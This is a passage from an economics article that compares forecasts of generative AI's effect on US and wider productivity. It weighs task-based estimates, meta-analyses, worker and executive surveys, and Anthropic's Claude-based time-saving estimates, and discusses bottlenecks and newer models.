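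Adoption is difficult to measure. In 2024, about 9 per cent of US firms used AI for some purpose, but only about 4 per cent used it to produce their goods or services. The OECD team starts from the lower figure because the formula requires the share of firms that use AI for all the tasks it could help with. A firm would not count as an adopter just because an employee occasionally drafts an email with a chatbot, as some of Noy and Zhang's participants did after the experiment.

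### The forecasts side by side

The next table separates TFP from labour productivity, and ten-year totals from yearly growth. Where forecasters gave only a yearly figure for TFP, the ten-year total is ten times that figure. Filippucci and colleagues converted the estimates by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel into the labour productivity figures shown.

| Forecast | Exposed share | Profitable or adopted share | Task saving or gain | TFP after ten years | TFP growth, points a year | Labour productivity growth, points a year |
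|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, US | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% higher | 0.064 | about 0.1 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 6.8% higher | 0.68 | about 1 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2024, US | by industry | 23% or 40% | 30% | 2.5–6% higher | 0.25–0.6 | 0.4–0.9 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2025, US and UK | by industry | 30–60% | 30% | – | – | 0.4–1.3 |
| Arnon, 2025, US | 40% | 23% | 25%, rising to 40% | 1.5% higher by 2035 | 0.2 at peak | – |
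| Filippucci and colleagues, 2026, US | by industry | by scenario | 30% | up to 9% higher | up to 0.9 | – |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2026, OECD and G20 | by industry | by country | 30% | – | – | 0.1–1 |

The forecasts use task savings of 25 to 40 per cent, but their ten-year TFP totals range from 0.66 to 9 per cent. Arnon starts with a lower saving than Acemoglu but forecasts more than twice the TFP gain.

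### Forecasts that do without the experiment

Forecasters who don't use Noy and Zhang's result, or any other experiment with generative AI, can reach similar totals. Briggs and Kodnani (2023), at the bank Goldman Sachs, relied on studies of whole firms that had adopted earlier, non-generative kinds of AI. Filippucci and colleagues put the average gain in workers' productivity in those studies at about 2.6 per cent a year. Aghion and Bunel made a second estimate by assuming that AI will match earlier technologies. Productivity growth rises by 0.8 percentage points a year if AI matches the digital boom in the US, and by 1.3 points if it matches electricity in Europe.

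Bontadini and colleagues work from national accounts instead of tasks. They note that the widest exposure measure includes tasks that AI could speed up only with software nobody has written yet. Such software is an investment, so they track what firms spend on software, research and similar assets, and how productively firms create these assets. They estimate that AI could add as much as 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the US, and about 0.3 points in Europe.

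In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an estimate based on Claude's judgement instead of trial results. For each of 100,000 conversations between users and Claude, the model estimated how long a professional would need to do the work without AI and how long it took with AI. By its estimates, the tasks would have taken about 1.4 hours on average without AI, and the time saving was about 80 per cent, twice what Noy and Zhang measured.

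The researchers weighted the savings on each task by the share of the occupation's time that the task takes up and by the occupation's share of US pay. They assumed no gain from tasks that did not appear in the conversations, and that the whole economy would adopt current models within ten years. They estimated that this would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or about 1.1 points to TFP growth. They present the estimate as an illustration of what current models could do rather than a prediction.

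The method converts time savings to logarithms, so a saving of 80 per cent counts as 1.61 and a saving of 40 per cent as 0.51. If the saving on the same tasks were 40 per cent, the estimate would fall from 1.8 to roughly 0.6 percentage points a year.

Anthropic tested Claude's estimates in two ways. It first reworded the question, which made little difference, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between versions. It then gave Claude the titles and descriptions of 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded their time. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, only slightly below the 0.50 for the developers' own advance estimates, even though the developers knew far more about the work.

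These tests fall well short of supporting the 80 per cent figure. They cover one kind of work, and only the time needed without AI. A correlation measures whether Claude can tell longer tasks from shorter ones, and it would not change if every estimate were doubled. Anthropic found that Claude tended to overestimate times, which would inflate the saving.

The estimate also leaves out time people spend after the conversation ends, such as checking or correcting Claude's work. Anthropic acknowledges that this probably overstates the saving. It notes that randomised trials have found savings of 56, 40, 26 and 14 per cent, and in one case a loss of time, and suggests that part of the difference may be because the trials used older models. Noy and Zhang's participants, by contrast, had to submit a finished text, so their 40 per cent saving accounts for any editing they chose to do.

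In January 2026, Anthropic's Economic Index report revised the estimate, using a million conversations and a similar number of records from businesses that had built Claude into their own software. This time the researchers multiplied each task's saving by Claude's success rate. This lowered the estimated gain in labour productivity growth from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 for the conversations and 1.0 for the business records. Claude also judged the success rates, and the calculation counts a failed attempt as saving nothing, although it may waste the user's time.

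The researchers then accounted for tasks that limit how much faster a whole job can be done. For example, a teacher who plans lessons faster still spends as long in the classroom. When the researchers assumed an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the tasks in an occupation, the gain fell further, to 0.8 points for the conversations and 0.6 for the business records.

The report also includes a much higher figure of about 5 points a year, which counting every task that appeared at least 15 times in the larger sample would give. The researchers instead used a cut-off of 200 times, which they chose because it reproduced the earlier 1.8 points.

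## Whether short writing tasks can stand for the whole economy

Acemoglu's forecast applies a single estimate of AI's savings, taken from studies of writing and customer service, to every task that AI can profitably do. He suspects that this makes even his forecast of 0.66 per cent too high, arguing that the early experiments tested AI on easy-to-learn tasks, while some of its later effects will come from hard-to-learn ones.

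### Easy and hard tasks

A task is easy to learn in this sense if it has a clear measure of success and a simple way to achieve it. For example, after a password reset, the customer can either log in or not. A task is hard to learn if the right choice depends heavily on context and there is no objective measure of whether people chose well, such as deciding how to reorganise a department. For hard tasks, an AI system has no record of successes to learn from and can do little more than imitate the people who already do the work.

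Acemoglu classes about 73 per cent of exposed tasks as easy and keeps the 27 per cent labour cost saving for them. For the rest he assumes a saving of 7 per cent, roughly a quarter as much. The average becomes

0.73 × 0.27 + 0.27 × 0.07 = 0.216, or 21.6 per cent

and the forecast falls to 0.53 per cent. Only the task saving changes. Neither of the new numbers is a measurement: the 73 per cent depends on Acemoglu's judgement of which tasks are easy, and the 7 per cent is an assumption. It isn't a very influential one, though. If AI saved nothing at all on hard tasks, the forecast would still be 0.49 per cent.

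Noy and Zhang's tasks are also probably not easy by this definition, because their graders agreed only moderately on which texts were good. GPT-3.5 still wrote good ones because it had learned from an enormous amount of human writing. The distinction fits some other kinds of AI better. Doctors can eventually check whether a woman had breast cancer, so reading mammograms has a clear measure of success. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, by the economist Imas, summarises a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which AI support cut the number of readings by 44 per cent and raised the number of cancers found. This saving was as large as the one Noy and Zhang found, and it came from a real workplace.

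### The average across many studies

Acemoglu averaged two studies, while Coupé and Wu (2025) collected 45 in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, covering work from programming and customer support to tutoring and short stories. Twenty of the studies give a percentage gain in their abstracts, averaging about 33 per cent. The median of all 1,161 estimates is 14.7 per cent, so a forecaster who reads only abstracts will overestimate the typical gain. Coupé and Wu's preferred average, which allows for the similarity of estimates from the same study, is 16.7 per cent.

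Publication bias could make even that figure too high. If researchers tend to publish small studies only when the effect is large, imprecise estimates will be larger on average than precise ones. Coupé and Wu therefore used the relationship between the estimates and their standard errors to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. They got 7.4 per cent assuming the bias grows in proportion to the standard error, and 16.7 per cent assuming it grows with the square of the standard error.

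They prefer 16.7 per cent, following the usual convention, and see little sign of serious bias. But the model that gives 7.4 per cent fits the data better by the measure they use elsewhere to choose between models, so it probably deserves more weight than they give it. Small studies may also find large effects simply because their designers picked tasks that suit the tool. A forecaster would want to correct for that too.

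In Acemoglu's formula, a labour cost saving of 16.7 per cent would give a TFP gain of 0.41 per cent, and one of 7.4 per cent would give 0.18. These totals are probably too low, because the average mixes measures of quality with measures of speed and output. For speed and output alone Coupé and Wu estimate 22.5 per cent, which would give 0.55 per cent. (The estimate for quality is 8 per cent, but the difference between the two is not statistically significant.)

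Coupé and Wu also checked whether experiments exaggerate AI's effect on productivity by comparing them with studies of natural experiments, such as Italy's ban on ChatGPT. Experiments show a stronger correlation between AI use and productivity, but not a significantly larger percentage gain. A correlation can be stronger simply because people in an experiment do similar work under similar conditions, so the stronger correlation is weak evidence that experiments overstate the savings.

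### Time saved in real jobs

Surveys of workers show much smaller time savings. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) reported average time savings of 3 per cent in Denmark. Bick, Blandin and Deming surveyed US workers and estimated the time saved at 1.4 per cent of all working hours.

These figures are consistent with the experiment because they are shares of all working time, while the 40 per cent is a share of the time one task takes. Bick and colleagues estimated that people used generative AI during 1 to 5 per cent of all work hours. If that work took 5 per cent of hours and would have taken another 1.4 per cent of hours without AI, the time saving on it was 1.4 ÷ 6.4, or 22 per cent. If it took only 1 per cent of hours, the saving was 58 per cent. Noy and Zhang's 40 per cent is near the middle of this range. The total savings were small mainly because people used AI for so little of their work.

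The estimated share of all US work hours saved by AI rose from 1.41 per cent in late 2024 to 2.17 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. These estimates come from *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, in which Bick, Blandin and Deming ask people who used AI for their job in the past week how many more hours they would have needed without it, and count everyone else as saving nothing. In business and financial occupations, Bick and colleagues found a rise from 1.5 to 3.2 per cent in the year to early 2026.

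Acemoglu's first three factors multiply to 1.24 per cent (0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27), the share of all labour costs that he expects AI to save after ten years. Workers report that AI already saves 2.17 per cent, more than he forecast for the whole decade. With his labour share, that would mean a TFP gain of about 1.2 per cent, provided that people put the saved hours to equally good use.

But workers may misjudge how much AI saves them. Becker and colleagues (2025), at the AI evaluation group METR, had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software they knew well, and allowed AI on a random selection of the tasks. According to Imas, the programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them 20 per cent faster. If workers in the US survey reported twice their actual savings, the true figure is 1.1 per cent, slightly below Acemoglu's.

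In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked survey answers from 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Of the chatbot users, 85 per cent said they had moved the time they saved to other tasks, and fewer than 10 per cent took more breaks or leisure. They also compared users with non-users before and after ChatGPT's release. Two years after the release, they found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out average effects above 2 per cent.

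This is weaker evidence about productivity than it may seem. A worker who finishes a report early and starts on something else records the same hours, and the employer may keep the gain. Humlum and Vestergaard had firms' accounts only up to 2022, so they could not test whether workplaces that adopted chatbots produced more. The estimates are also too imprecise to detect a productivity gain as small as 0.66 per cent.

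Executives report small effects of AI on productivity so far. Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, and Imas reports that over 80 per cent saw no effect on their firm's productivity in the past three years. The executives surveyed expect a gain of 1.4 per cent over the next three. Baslandze and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 US finance chiefs, whose answers imply that AI raised labour productivity in 2025 by about 0.8 per cent in finance and high-skill services, and by about 0.4 per cent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services.

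National statistics are harder to interpret because many things affect productivity in a single year. Imas cites an estimate by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that US productivity grew by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, against an average of 1.4 per cent over the previous decade. If AI caused even a tenth of that 1.3-point acceleration, it contributed more than the 0.1 points a year that Acemoglu's forecast implies for labour productivity.

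The newest survey evidence on the tasks covered and the speed of adoption comes from *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* by Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026). Workers saw the ten most important tasks in their occupation and reported which they did and which they used generative AI for. In two-fifths of tasks, more than 20 per cent of the people who do the task use AI for it, but the share never exceeds 70 per cent. Exposure scores account for 7 to 44 per cent of the variation in use across tasks, depending on the score. Clerical work, for example, has high scores but relatively low use, which Bick and colleagues suggest may be due to privacy rules and modest technical skills.

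An exposed share of 20 or 40 per cent is therefore a poor description of where people use AI now, though it may become a better one. Bick and colleagues also found that people who use AI for one task are more likely to use it for others, perhaps because they only have to learn the tool once. If so, low current use would be a reason to expect a slow start, but not a smaller eventual total.

### The steps AI does not speed up

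Suppose a grant writer spends eight hours of a 40-hour week drafting, and the rest on meetings, budgets and approvals. Cutting drafting time by 40 per cent frees 3.2 hours. If each application needs the same mix of work as before, the writer can complete 8.7 per cent more of them. Even if drafting took no time, the increase would be only 25 per cent.

The formula already accounts for this, because it multiplies the saving by the share of work that AI affects. A forecaster who made a further deduction for the unaided 32 hours would count them twice. The problem arises when the freed hours have no equally valuable use. If one manager approves every application and has no time to spare, more drafts only lengthen the queue. Imas gives the example of a programmer who writes code twice as fast but still has to wait for colleagues to review it. He adds that the unaided steps may take longer if nobody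 has adapted them to AI's output.

AI also creates work. Among Danish users whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots, Humlum and Vestergaard found that 12 per cent had new work because of them. Across all workplaces, about 35 per cent of the new AI-related tasks consisted of reviewing AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10 per cent had extra work because of chatbots, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of them. Noy and Zhang timed only the writer. Any time that readers, reviewers or managers lose would reduce the labour cost saving, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

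Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model how bottlenecks affect the whole economy over longer periods. In their model, output depends on a chain of tasks that cannot easily replace one another, so the slowest-improving tasks hold back the total. They assume that machines gradually take over tasks in research as well as in production. In their main simulation, output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 per cent higher by 2060. They warn that these numbers are very preliminary, and that the weakest part is their use of ChatGPT to estimate how quickly past automation spread. Still, the model gives a reason to doubt that large savings on many tasks must soon produce a large gain in total output.

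### Newer models

On the other hand, the experiment used GPT-3.5, which is long out of date. AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves, now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, whereas Noy and Zhang's tasks took less than half an hour.

A bigger saving on the same tasks would help the forecast less than one might expect. If AI did all of the affected work for nothing, Acemoglu's formula would give

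0.20 × 0.23 × 1.00 × 0.535 = 0.0246, or 2.5 per cent

and a saving of 80 per cent, as in Anthropic's estimate, would give 2.0 per cent. Better models matter more if they can do tasks that older ones could not, or if they make AI worth using on more of them. With an exposed share of 40 per cent and a profitable share of 50 per cent, both of which other forecasters have used, the original 27 per cent saving would give 2.9 per cent. An agent that can look up a customer's history, check its facts and revise a document changes the tasks covered as well as the time saved on each.

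Results from trials with newer models are mixed. Cruces and colleagues (2026), whose study Imas describes, gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve, with or without an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Access raised scores by 0.83 standard deviations among people with more education and by 1.24 among those with less. Noy and Zhang found that writing quality rose by 0.45 standard deviations. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but a business problem is more open-ended than a press release, and gains this large make Acemoglu's 7 per cent for hard tasks look pessimistic. However, the published effects are for scores, so they don't give a new time saving for the formula.

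Two trials that did time people found no statistically significant time saving. METR's trial found a 19 per cent slowdown. Shen and Tamkin had 52 software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, and those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, which was not a statistically significant difference. The engineers with AI also scored 50 per cent on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67 per cent for those without it.

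Both trials put people in situations where a chatbot saves the least time, either because they already knew the software very well or because they were there to learn. METR's programmers used early-2025 tools, and agents have improved so much since that the slowdown is a poor guide to the effect of current ones. None of the trials in Imas's review, which runs to March 2026, timed people who could hand an agent a whole day's work. The time saved on such work would depend mostly on how long people take to give instructions and check the result.

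### What the formula leaves out

Acemoglu lists four ways AI can raise productivity: it can take over tasks from people, help people with tasks they still do, improve tasks that machines already do, and create new tasks and products. His 0.66 per cent estimate covers only savings on work that people do now. The formula has no term for the other two, so changing the task saving or the exposed share cannot account for them.

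He sets aside improvements to machines because, he argues, generative AI affects different tasks from those that earlier digital technology automated. This seems hasty. The kind of neural network behind ChatGPT also helps control robots and detect card fraud, jobs that machines already did. Much of the growth from electricity and cheap steel came from improving processes that were already mechanical.

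Acemoglu accepts that new tasks could matter more than savings on existing ones. He leaves new tasks out partly because some may be harmful, and estimates that manipulative products could raise GDP by 2 per cent while making people worse off. That estimate relies on studies of social media and gives no reason to expect harmful products to outnumber useful ones. His argument also concerns welfare, but a forecast of GDP or TFP should count what people pay for, whether or not it is good for them.

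Evidence from an earlier generation of AI suggests that new products can matter to firms without raising productivity much. Babina and colleagues (2023) tracked US firms' hiring of AI specialists up to 2018. In Imas's summary, firms that invested substantially more in AI had about 20 per cent higher sales after eight years and developed more new products, but their sales per worker and total factor productivity did not rise. Some of the extra sales may have been taken from competitors.

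The experiment also leaves out reorganisation. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare AI with the electric dynamo. Factories first used electricity to replace the belts that carried power from a steam engine to each machine, which saved some energy. A further gain came when owners realised that machines no longer had to stand near the engine and rearranged their factories. An experiment in the first year of electric power could have measured the energy saved but not the gain from new layouts. Such changes take time and money, and measured productivity can fall at first while firms pay for them.

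The largest omission is research. In 2024 Acemoglu set aside the possibility that AI would transform science because he thought this unlikely within ten years. That reason has not held up well, since by late 2026 AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and leading AI companies were using it for a growing share of their own research. The journal version of his paper came out before most of these results.

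His conclusion could still be right even if his reason for it is wrong. No proof adds to GDP when it first appears, and most never do. A discovery in biology can be worth a great deal, but before it adds to output, a company has to turn it into a drug, test the drug for years and persuade doctors to prescribe it. Even Baily and colleagues, who are optimistic about AI in research, expect its effect on productivity growth to depend on how quickly firms can absorb it. For a forecast that ends in 2034, faster research matters most in fields where results can be used within months, such as software and AI itself.
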